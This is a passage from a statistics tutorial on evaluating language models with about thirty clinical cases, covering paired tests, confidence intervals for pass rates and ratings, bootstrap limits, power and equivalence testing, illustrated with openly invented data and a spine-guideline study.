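| Invented data | 0 | 2 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Rearranged data | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Both versions have the same ratings for each model, the same lead of 0.37 points and the same Mann-Whitney p-value of 0.11. In the rearranged version, the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.26 instead of 0.009. B wins 15 cases and A wins 10, which gives a sign test p-value of 0.42.

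### Overlapping intervals

Many papers show each model's mean with its own confidence interval, but these intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that overlap means no significant difference among common misinterpretations of confidence intervals. For the invented data, the 95% intervals for the mean rating are 3.15 to 3.79 for A and 3.48 to 4.19 for B, an overlap of about 0.3 points. The interval for the paired difference is 0.367 ± 2.045 × 0.131, or 0.10 to 0.63, which excludes zero.

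The rule fails even for separate cases. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, gives an example in which two methods each have an error bar of ±1.0. The errors add as squares, so the error bar of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. A gap of 1.5 is significant, although the two bars overlap by half a point. When Nicholls showed scientists a chart like this in informal polls, a large majority said the methods were statistically equivalent.

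Separate intervals are even less informative when the models share cases. The error bar of the difference can be anything from the difference of the two bars, if the scores are perfectly correlated, to their sum, if they are perfectly negatively correlated. The bars for A and B are 0.32 and 0.35, so the bar for B's lead of 0.37 could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.68. It is actually 0.27, which can't be worked out from the two intervals. Whatever the correlation, the difference is significant if the intervals do not overlap, and not significant if one lies entirely inside the other. Otherwise, the two intervals alone can't settle whether it is significant. A chart of two models on the same cases should therefore include the interval for the difference.

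### One case can change the verdict

The p-value of 0.016 is not very secure because it depends on only 13 cases. If the two ratings were swapped on one of the four cases where A scored 3 and B scored 4, B would win 10 cases and A would win 3.

| Test | Uses the pairing | p-value | p-value after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Yes | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Signed-rank | Yes | 0.016 | 0.057 |
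| Paired permutation | Yes | 0.017 | 0.063 |
| Sign test | Yes | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| McNemar, exact | Yes | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| Mann-Whitney U | No | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Welch's t-test | No | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Fisher's exact test on acceptable answers | No | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Three of the four paired tests that were significant at the 5% level no longer are. A smaller change has less effect. If the clinicians had given B a 3 instead of a 4 on that case, the models would have tied on it, the split would be 10 to 2 and the sign test would give p = 0.039.

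Asking the models again, or asking another panel of clinicians, could easily produce a swap like this in one case out of thirty. In the coding experiment by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, repeated runs gave mixed results on about a fifth of the problems. After the swap, B's average lead falls only from 0.37 to 0.30, and its confidence interval moves from between 0.10 and 0.63 to between 0.02 and 0.58. The evidence is nearly the same before and after the swap, but a reader who sees only "significant" or "not significant" would think the studies disagreed.

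### A spine guideline study

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5*, asked both models the same 121 questions about fractured vertebrae. They took 34 open questions directly from the guidelines and turned the guidelines' recommendations into 87 closed ones. Four senior spine surgeons, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. The researchers averaged the four ratings, which is sound, and compared the models with Mann-Whitney tests. They chose the test because it suits ordinal data and does not require a normal distribution, but neither reason bears on whether the scores are paired.

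The missing correlation could change the conclusion for some results. DeepSeek averaged 4.44 and ChatGPT 4.27 on the clarity of the open answers (p = 0.48). Based on the published standard deviations, this difference would be significant in a paired t-test if the correlation between the two models' scores were above about 0.6. ChatGPT's lead in comprehensiveness (4.28 to 3.82, p = 0.03) would stop being significant only if the correlation were below about −0.5.

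For the accuracy of closed answers, ChatGPT averaged 4.36 and DeepSeek 3.98. A Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.11, and the researchers called the models comparable. The standard deviations were 0.70 and 1.04, so the standard deviation of the differences cannot be more than their sum, 1.74. Even at that maximum, a paired t-test on the 87 questions would give a p-value of about 0.045, and if the two models' scores were uncorrelated it would give 0.006. The Mann-Whitney test did not detect the difference mostly because DeepSeek's scores were more scattered. A quarter of its answers got the full 5 points, and their high ranks offset the low ranks of its poor answers.

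The poor answers matter more to patients. Of the 87 closed questions, DeepSeek scored below 3 for accuracy on 14 and ChatGPT on 4. If these were 18 different questions, the discordant pairs would split 14 to 4, and McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.03. If ChatGPT's 4 were all among DeepSeek's 14, the split would be 10 to 0 and the p-value 0.002. Any overlap between these extremes also gives a p-value below 0.05. This calculation is exploratory, because it picks one quality among several after the results are known. It also treats the closed questions as independent, although they came from only 34 clinical questions, which probably makes the p-values too small.

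A paired analysis would need the two models' scores for each question, which cannot be recovered from the published means and standard deviations. For the 34 open questions, the analyst would subtract one model's average rating from the other's for each question and run a signed-rank or paired t-test on the differences. For the closed questions, the analyst would first average the differences that belong to the same clinical question, which leaves at most 34 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model the dependence between scores for the same question or from the same rater, and they suggest mixed models for future studies. The surgeons have already rated both models on all 121 questions, so they would not need to rate anything again.

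## Confidence intervals for pass rates and average scores at thirty cases

Model B gave an acceptable answer (rated 4 or 5) on 20 of the thirty invented cases, a pass rate of 67%. Its pass rate on all similar cases could be well above or below that, and several methods give a confidence interval for it. Their intervals are nearly the same when the observed pass rate is moderate but differ a lot when it is close to 100%, as it often is for good models.

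### Four intervals for one pass rate

The *textbook interval*, also known as the Wald interval, needs only the pass rate p and the number of cases n:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For B, the standard error is 0.086 and the interval runs from 50% to 84%. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate, which makes the interval unreliable when that rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model passes 27 cases, the interval extends to 101%. If it passes all thirty, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

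The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, goes through the possible true pass rates one by one. It calculates the standard error at each candidate and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of these standard errors. (The C² interval for the Mann-Whitney effect works in the same way.) With z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

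For B this gives 0.648 ± 0.160, or 49% to 81%. The centre is slightly below the observed 67% because it is the pass rate B would have with about four imaginary extra cases, half of them passes (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut that adds two passes and two failures, then applies the textbook formula to the new total, here 22 out of 34. It also gives 49% to 81%.

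The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. For B, which passed 20 of thirty cases, the lower limit is 47%, the true pass rate at which a model would pass 20 or more cases only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 83%, the rate at which a model would pass 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Software finds both limits from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For x passes in n cases, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The coverage is at least 95% and usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary.

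A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true pass rate was before the study. Updating the prior with the data gives the *posterior*. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the posterior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%. For B, the interval runs from 49% to 81%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, an interpretation that an ordinary confidence interval does not allow.

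| Interval | 20 of 30 pass | 27 of 30 pass | 30 of 30 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 49.8% to 83.5% | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 48.8% to 80.8% | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 47.2% to 82.7% | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 48.6% to 80.8% | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

Confidence intervals for pass rates and average scores are wide at thirty cases. According to Anglin, a model with a true pass rate of 70% needs 78 cases for an Agresti-Coull interval of plus or minus 10 points, and 320 cases for plus or minus 5 points.

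In the formulas, n is the number of cases the rate covers, which may be smaller than the number in the study. If eight of the thirty cases are emergencies and the model recognises all eight, its detection rate is 100%, but the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is only 63%.

### No harmful answers in thirty

Suppose that clinicians check thirty answers and find none that could harm a patient. If the true rate of harmful answers were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so a clean result would not be surprising. The upper limit for the harm rate is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

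upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of thirty answers is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the rate of harmful answers is 9.5%, so the study is compatible with a model that gives a harmful answer to nearly one patient in ten. The common "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which gives 10% here. To get the limit below 1%, clinicians would have to check 299 answers and find no harm in any.

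This is a one-sided 95% limit, because for safety only the upper end matters. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its formula has 0.025 in place of 0.05 and its upper limit is 11.6%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) applies the two-sided version to the probability that a model's responses differ before and after an update, which could still be as high as 11.6% if thirty independent draws show no difference. *Scoring What Matters* also notes that bootstrap and t intervals, the usual methods for averages, can shrink to a single point at zero when every observation is zero.

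### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For every data set they computed textbook, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, adding Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for single pass rates. Coverage varied by only about 0.1 percentage points across five runs with different random seeds.

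The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level even with few questions, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide. The textbook interval's coverage was 92.5% with 100 questions. With thirty, its exact average coverage over all true rates from 0 to 100%, calculated from binomial probabilities, is 87.5%, so about one interval in eight misses the true rate instead of the intended one in twenty.

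Coverage varies widely around the average, depending on the true pass rate. With thirty cases, the textbook interval has 96% coverage if the true rate is 50%, but only 78% if it is 95%, mostly because one study in five would have thirty passes and an interval of zero width. At a true rate of 95%, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both have 94% coverage and the Clopper-Pearson interval has 98%.

Other simulations gave similar results. Anglin found that when pass rates were high and there were fewer than 50 cases, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90% and occasionally around 60%. Arawjo used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, many of them near the ends of that range. With thirty cases, coverage was 80% for the textbook interval and 96% for Wilson's. On samples of thirty drawn from real benchmark results, coverage was 91% for the textbook interval and 96% for Wilson's.

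Statisticians who have proposed newer intervals still recommend Wilson's for general use. *Improving interval estimation of binomial proportions* recommends Wilson's interval when nothing is known about the true rate, and its own when the rate is known to be near 0 or 1. *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025), which is about small medical samples, claims an advantage for its new method mainly when the true rate is below 10% or above 90%, and found little difference from Wilson's interval elsewhere.

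### The advantage of knowing the prior

The Bayesian intervals had an unfair advantage in the main experiment because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and the Bayesian method used the same distribution as its prior. When the two match, a 95% Bayesian interval has an average coverage of exactly 95%, whatever the number of questions. For a single pass rate, the simulation could therefore only confirm that the code was right.

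The appendix has a fairer test, which keeps the uniform prior but draws the true rates from three other distributions, concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals came out too wide, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and improved quickly with more questions. Results were similar when the researchers fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 data sets for each. The Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the textbook ones, especially with few questions.

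None of these tests used a true rate above 95%, where the uniform prior is least suitable. After thirty passes out of thirty, the middle 95% of the posterior ends at 99.9%, so this interval can never contain a true rate of 100%. Arawjo's simulations used true rates up to 98%, and the lowest coverage in any setting was 81% for the Bayesian interval and 91% for Wilson's.

The objection weakens the case for Bayesian intervals, but the reasons to avoid the textbook interval still hold. For a single pass rate, the Wilson interval is the simpler choice because it uses no prior, and it did as well as the Bayesian interval in the main experiment.

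### Questions that share a scenario

In a second experiment, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions into tasks, some easier for the model than others. Textbook intervals with clustered standard errors still had low coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each task had the right coverage at every sample size. The tasks differed a lot, with a typical intraclass correlation of about 0.6, so the results apply best to questions that are close variants of each other.

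The researchers knew of no ready-made frequentist method for this situation, meaning one that works without a prior. Anglin has since tested a simple one. The analyst divides the number of questions by the design effect and then shrinks it again, because a few clusters give only a rough idea of how much clusters vary:

effective number = (n / design effect) × (1.96 / t)²

Here t is the multiplier from the t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The effective number replaces n in the Wilson formula. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1, the Agresti-Coull interval had 94.7% coverage with both corrections and 93.0% without the second.

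In the oncology nursing study, an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.3 reduced the effective sample size from 33 questions to about 20. With ten scenarios, t is 2.26, so the second correction reduces it further to 15. If a chatbot passed 22 of the 33 questions, the Wilson interval would be 50% to 80% without the corrections and 41% to 85% with them.

### The difference between two pass rates

The third and fourth experiments compared two models. When the models answered separate sets of questions, the textbook interval for the difference between their pass rates contained the true difference far less often than stated in small samples. The Bayesian method draws thousands of possible pass rates from each model's posterior and uses the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Its coverage was excellent at every sample size, and the method also gives the probability that one model is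 better. If the two models in the invented example had answered separate sets of cases, the probability that B has the higher pass rate would be about 90%, given uniform priors.

Bowyer and colleagues also looked at the odds ratio, which compares the models' odds of passing. In the invented data, B's odds are 20 to 10 and A's are 15 to 15, so the odds ratio is 2. The standard interval, from Fisher's exact test, has guaranteed coverage but was very wide. With thirty questions per model, 6.5% of the intervals were infinitely wide.

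They mention a better frequentist interval for the difference, by Robert Newcombe, but did not test it because it is harder to program and missing from standard libraries. It is not very hard. The analyst calculates a Wilson interval for each model and combines the distances from each pass rate to its limits:

lower limit = (pB − pA) − √((pB − lower limit for B)² + (upper limit for A − pA)²)

The upper limit uses the opposite ends. In the invented data, B leads by 17 points, and the interval runs from −8 to 39 points when the data are treated as separate cases.

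The researchers found that when both models answered the same questions, every non-Bayesian method they tested severely underperformed in small samples. They tested the textbook paired interval, the bootstrap and several methods that ignore the pairing. They left out intervals designed for paired proportions, such as Tango's score interval, Newcombe's paired method and the Bonett-Price interval. These are well known in medicine, where researchers often compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes simulations by Wenzel and Zapf in which Tango's interval and a nonparametric one did best at every sample size. The R package ratesci, described in its guide *Paired contrasts*, calculates intervals for paired proportions.

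Arawjo compared the missing methods with the Bayesian one in simulations, deliberately including lopsided cases in which nearly all the discordant pairs favoured one model.

| Interval for the paired difference | Coverage, 30 simulated cases | Coverage, 30 real benchmark items | Lowest coverage in any simulated setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 98.3% | 97.5% | 91.7% |
| Newcombe | 98.1% | 97.1% | 91.0% |
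| Bayesian, paired | 98.0% | 96.6% | 89.0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 76.4% | 91.0% | 1.0% |

The Bonett-Price interval was at least as reliable as the Bayesian one, slightly narrower on average and much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 questions. It draws 10,000 random combinations of pass rates, then weights each one by how well it fits the data, and few fit when there are many questions. The claim about non-Bayesian methods therefore holds only for the ones Bowyer and colleagues tried.

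The Bonett-Price interval is easy to calculate by hand. In the invented data, only B was acceptable on 6 cases and only A on 1. The method adds one to each of these counts and two to the number of cases, giving shares of 7/32 and 2/32. Their difference is 0.156 and their sum is 0.281:

difference ± 1.96 × √((sum − difference²) / (n + 2))

The Bonett-Price interval is 0.156 ± 0.176, or −2 to 33 percentage points. It includes zero, which is consistent with the p-value of 0.07 from McNemar's mid-p test on the same counts. The textbook paired interval, which uses the raw counts, runs from 0.4 to 33 points. It excludes zero, so a reader using it would conclude that B is better.

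### F1 scores

Some clinical tasks ask a model to find the few patients who need something. The usual score is *F1*, which combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Suppose ten of thirty patients are emergencies. The model flags eight of them, misses two and raises three false alarms. Its F1 is 16/(16 + 3 + 2), or 0.76.

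F1 is not an average over cases, so the textbook formula does not apply directly. Bowyer and colleagues compared an adapted version of the formula, the bootstrap and a Bayesian interval. The bootstrap's coverage fell below the stated level. The Bayesian interval's coverage stayed close to it, although its prior again matched the simulation. Anglin found that, when 10% of cases were positive and samples had 30 to 100 cases, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary case to each of the four possible outcomes before resampling almost always restored coverage to about 95%.

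Anglin knows of no readily available formula for a confidence interval for F1, but the analyst can derive one from the Wilson interval. F1 does not depend on the patients whom the model correctly left unflagged. Of the other 13 patients in the example, 8 are true positives. If J is that share, F1 equals 2J/(1 + J). F1 rises with J, so the analyst can calculate the Wilson limits for 8 out of 13 (0.36 and 0.82) and put them into this formula. This gives an interval for F1 of 0.52 to 0.90, compared with 0.56 to 0.96 from the adapted textbook formula.

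### Average ratings and intervals that change width

For a mean rating, the standard choice is the *t interval*:

mean ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings and t is 2.045 for thirty cases. This formula gave the earlier interval for B's mean rating (3.48 to 4.19). It also gave the interval for B's lead over A when applied to the case-by-case differences.

The interval's width depends on s, the sample standard deviation, which is itself estimated from the thirty cases. For normally distributed scores, (n − 1) × s² divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With thirty cases, s therefore falls between 0.74 and 1.26 times the true standard deviation in 95% of samples. If model B's true standard deviation is 0.95, two studies of B with the same design could report margins as different as plus or minus 0.26 and plus or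 minus 0.45 around the mean.

A narrow interval from thirty cases may come from a precise study or from a sample that happened to have few extreme cases. Using a multiplier of 2.045 instead of 1.96 makes up for this on average. If the scores are normally distributed, some intervals will be too short and others too long, but over repeated samples exactly 95% of them will contain the true mean.

The t interval can fail for ratings with a ceiling. Suppose a model gets a 5 on 95% of cases and a 1 on the rest, so its true mean is 4.8. In 21% of studies, all thirty ratings would be 5s, the standard deviation would be zero and the interval would run from 5 to 5. The t interval would contain 4.8 in only 78% of studies. The same failure occurs with a pass rate of 95%. A study with ratings like these should report the share of 1s with a Wilson interval.

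The t interval works well for less extreme ratings. Arawjo simulated thirteen distributions of 5-point ratings, including some bunched at the top and some split between the two ends. With thirty cases, the t interval had 94.7% coverage, and the lowest coverage for any distribution and sample size was 92.7%.

Arawjo's preferred method for a single mean rating, the *logit-t interval*, did slightly better, with 95.7% and 93.8%. It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, calculates the t interval on the logit scale and converts it back, so the limits can't fall outside the rating scale. For B it gives 3.45 to 4.15. For the mean difference between two models, the ordinary t interval had 94.8% coverage with thirty cases, but its coverage fell to 74% in the worst setting, compared with 89% for the logit-t interval. Some of the worst settings in these simulations had fewer than thirty cases.

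### Why the bootstrap does not rescue a small sample

Many papers use the bootstrap because it needs no formula. The computer draws thirty cases at random from the thirty in the study, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the mean of the drawn cases, repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the means as the *percentile interval*. To compare two models on the same cases, it draws whole cases so that each pair of ratings stays together.

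With thirty cases, the percentile bootstrap interval is about 6% narrower than the t interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives two reasons. First, resampling treats the thirty cases as the whole population, so its variance divides by 30 where the usual formula divides by 29. This makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(29/30), or 0.983. Second, the percentiles correspond to a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the t interval's 2.045, a factor of 0.958. The two factors multiply to 0.942. B's interval becomes 3.50 to 4.17, and the interval for its lead over A becomes 0.11 to 0.62 instead of 0.10 to 0.63.

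For normal scores, the narrower interval's coverage is just under 94%. Arawjo found 93.5% coverage for single-model ratings with thirty cases. The loss is small, but it contradicts the common belief, which Hesterberg calls backward, that the bootstrap is for small samples and classical methods are for large ones.

The shortfall is larger when the analyst resamples within small groups, because the correction then depends on the size of each group. With five cases from each of six specialties, the standard error is √(4/5), or 0.89, times what it should be. Hesterberg gives the example of a British government survey with two people per group, where the factor is √(1/2), or 0.71.

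Many programs also offer the *BCa* (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval, which adjusts the percentiles used as endpoints. One adjustment depends on the share of resampled means that fall below the observed mean, and the other on skewness, estimated by leaving out one case at a time. Ratings of good models are usually skewed, with a long tail of poor answers, and a correct interval has to extend further towards that tail in case the sample contained too few poor answers. The percentile interval makes only about a third of the necessary correction for skewness.

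BCa does not correct the narrowness or allow for the uncertainty in s. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings, its average coverage over all sample sizes was 93.5%, the same as the percentile interval's. For differences between two models, BCa's coverage was 92.3% and the percentile interval's was 93.2%. Hesterberg's *expanded percentile interval* corrects the narrowness by using more extreme percentiles, which with thirty cases are about the 1.9th and 98.1th instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

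Taking more bootstrap resamples reduces the random noise in the interval but adds no information beyond the original thirty cases. If none of those cases has a harmful answer, no resample will have one either. Reducing the noise is still worthwhile, because two people who analyse the same data should get the same interval. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, and 15,000 to keep each tail within 10% of its intended 2.5%.

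Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases. For an average rating, the bootstrap is no better than the t interval unless the ratings are strongly skewed. In that case, Hesterberg's simulations support using the *bootstrap t interval*, which resamples the ratio of the error to its standard error instead of the mean. Its coverage was 95.9% for thirty ratings in Arawjo's simulations, but it is also useless when all the ratings are the same.

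### Recommended intervals

| Outcome | Recommended 95% interval for about thirty cases | Result in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of one model | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% | B: 49% to 81% |
| No harmful answers found | One-sided limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 0% to 9.5% |
| Pass rate with several questions per scenario | Wilson with the effective number of questions | 22 of 33: 41% to 85% |
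| Difference in pass rates, same cases | Bonett-Price | −2 to 33 points |
| Difference in pass rates, separate cases | Newcombe's combination of two Wilson intervals | −8 to 39 points |
| F1 score | Wilson limits for J, converted to F1, or a Bayesian interval | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Mean rating of one model | t interval, or logit-t if ratings are near the top of the scale | B: 3.48 to 4.19 |
| Mean difference in rating, same cases | t interval on the case-by-case differences | 0.10 to 0.63 points |
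| Mean difference in rating, separate cases | Welch's t interval | −0.10 to 0.84 points |
| Mann-Whitney effect, separate cases | C² or Brunner-Munzel | 0.47 to 0.74 (C²) |

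## How large a difference thirty cases can detect

In the invented study, B scored 0.37 points higher than A. Before collecting ratings, researchers can calculate how large a difference thirty cases are likely to detect. They usually plan for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

### The smallest detectable difference

An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimates would scatter evenly around that threshold and half of all studies would fall short of it. For 80% of studies to exceed the threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean:

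smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

A gap can therefore be statistically significant even if it is much smaller than the study could reliably detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models whose scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049, but a study would need about twice as many questions to have 80% power to detect a gap of that size.

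For thirty paired cases, the smallest detectable difference is 0.51 (2.80/√30) times the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences, or 0.53 times with the t-distribution. In the invented data that standard deviation is 0.72, so thirty cases can detect a lead of about 0.37 points. Detecting 0.2 points would take about 100 cases.

For separate cases and a Mann-Whitney U test, the usual formula is Gottfried Noether's from 1987:

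cases per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (6 × (effect − 0.5)²)

With thirty cases per model, the Mann-Whitney effect has to be at least 0.5 + 2.80/√180, or 0.71, to be detected with 80% power. In the invented data it was 0.61, and detecting an effect that small would take 101 cases per model. Some papers, including *A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables*, print the one-sided version of the formula, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96. Using that version for a two-sided test makes the sample about a fifth too small.

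Noether's formula assumes that there are no ties, so it overestimates the number of cases needed when the scores are ratings. *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) derives a formula that allows for ties. In its example with scores from 0 to 3, the new formula gave 85 animals per group, while Noether's gave 134. For the invented ratings, it gives 90 cases per model instead of 101.

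Their method also gives a practical way to choose the difference to look for. It starts from known ratings for one group, and an expert judges which change would matter. In the same example, a pathologist considered it relevant if a quarter of the animals with scores below the maximum got worse by one point. Suppose clinicians set a similar standard for model A, that a quarter of its answers rated below 5 should improve by one point. The mean would then rise by 0.23 points and the effect would be 0.57. Detecting this would take about 250 separate cases per model. If both models answered the same cases, and the differences were as scattered as in the invented data, it would take about 80.

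### Yes/no outcomes and precision

McNemar's exact test needs at least six discordant cases, meaning cases that only one model gets right, to reach significance. In a sample of thirty, a model must therefore lead by at least 20 percentage points, even if it gets right every case the other model does. For 80% power, such a model's true lead has to be about 25 points, or about 21 points with the mid-p version of the test, which needs only five discordant cases.

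The required lead is larger if the other model also wins some cases. Kotawala's formula for the number of cases can be written as:

cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (discordant share − difference²) / difference²

In the invented data, 7 of 30 cases are discordant and B leads by 5 cases. If the true proportions were the same, 80% power would take about 59 cases, twice as many as comparing mean ratings of the same answers would take. The exact test would need somewhat more.

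Most online calculators assume that each model is tested on separate cases, and adjusting their answer by multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation between the two models can give too few cases. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 cases, but Kotawala found that this shortcut gave 515 with three of the five formulas and programs tested.

| Thirty cases per model | Smallest difference with 80% power | Seen in the invented data |
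|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.37 points | 0.37 points |
| t-test, separate cases | 0.66 points | 0.37 points |
| Mann-Whitney U, separate cases | Effect of 0.71 | Effect of 0.61 |
| McNemar exact, one model wins every discordant case | 25 percentage points | 17 percentage points, with one case lost |

Researchers who only want to describe one model can instead choose the number of cases by how narrow a confidence interval they want. If a model passes half of thirty cases, the Wilson interval extends 17 points on either side. Narrowing this to 5 points takes 385 cases by the textbook formula (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²) and 381 by Wilson's.

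All these calculations depend on the difference the researchers choose. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that reconstructs psychiatric histories from hospital records, is a rare clinical example of a sample size calculated in advance. Its developers calculated that they needed 52 discharge summaries for 95% power to detect a large effect, defined as 0.5 on Jacob Cohen's scale for chi-squared tests. They correctly counted documents rather than the many events within each one. But detecting a medium effect (0.3) would have required 145 documents, and a label such as "large" does not show which errors would matter to patients. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend planning for a clinically important difference, but they acknowledge that acceptable thresholds for many measures are still unsettled.

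The calculation also needs a standard deviation, usually taken from a pilot study or earlier results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin for the uncertainty in a pilot estimate. The margin should be generous, because with a pilot of thirty cases and normally distributed differences, the calculated number of cases can easily be anywhere from 55% to 158% of the number needed.

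### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

If a study can detect only large differences, it will usually find nothing significant when the true difference is moderate. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) discusses a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. In one subgroup, the rate of fatal or brain bleeding with the drug was 0.86 times the rate with placebo (p = 0.71), and the trial's investigators concluded that the drug did not increase such bleeding. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.87, so the data were compatible with almost twice the placebo rate.

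The same mistake occurs in research on language models. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much prompt wording changes the verdicts of models used as judges. An early version with three judges from one company reported no effect on factuality judgements. A later version tested 24 judges, and only four had an effect within the range the researchers considered negligible.

In the invented data, B's lead in acceptable answers was not significant, but its confidence interval runs from −2 to 33 percentage points. Calling the models "comparable" on this evidence would ignore the possibility that B gives an acceptable answer for one more patient in every three.

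### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that two models are similar, researchers have to choose a *margin*, the largest difference that would not matter clinically, before they see the data. Two models are *equivalent* if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. One model is *non-inferior* to another if the interval rules out its being worse by more than the margin. Drug regulators use both methods, and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls for a two-sided 95% interval in each case.

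Suppose clinicians had agreed before the invented study that an average difference of less than 0.3 points would not matter. The interval for B's lead is 0.10 to 0.63 points.

| Claim | Requirement for B's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B is better than A | Whole interval above 0 | Shown |
| B is non-inferior to A | Whole interval above −0.3 | Shown |
| A is non-inferior to B | Whole interval below 0.3 | Not shown |
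| A and B are equivalent | Whole interval between −0.3 and 0.3 | Not shown |

B is better, but the study can't settle whether its lead is large enough to matter. For acceptable answers, with a margin of 10 percentage points, the interval of −2 to 33 shows that B is non-inferior. It doesn't show that B is better or that the models are equivalent.

To show that two models are equivalent, the estimated difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors inside both ends of the equivalence range. If the models are truly equal, an 80% chance of this requires a margin of 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, which is 0.43 points for the thirty invented cases. A margin of 0.3 points would take about 61 cases, and a margin of 0.2 about 136.

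When a sample is too small to rule out a relevant difference, the EMA draft calls it bad practice to pick a margin just because the study can meet it. It advises researchers to acknowledge that they can't show what they set out to show. The draft also says the margin should be smaller than the difference a superiority trial would look for. A hospital might accept slightly worse answers from a model that runs on its own computers and keeps patient data there. Under the draft, an advantage like this can count in the final decision, but it can't justify a wider margin when the study is planned.

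Careless studies tend to make models look alike, which makes a false claim less likely in a test for a difference but more likely in a test for equivalence. If the cases are so easy that both models get a 5 on nearly all of them, or if tired raters give almost every answer a 4, the confidence interval for the difference will be narrow and close to zero even if the models differ on harder cases. A study of equivalence therefore needs evidence that its cases and raters can distinguish a good model from a poor one. One way to get this evidence is to include a model known to be weaker.

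### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose B's true lead is 0.2 points and many teams each estimate it from thirty cases, with a standard error of 0.13. An estimate has to exceed 0.26 points to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the lead. The table shows results for several true leads, using the normal approximation.

| True lead of B | Chance that B's lead is significant | Average estimate when it is | Overstatement |
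|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 points | 12% | 0.32 points | 3.2 times |
| 0.20 points | 33% | 0.34 points | 1.7 times |
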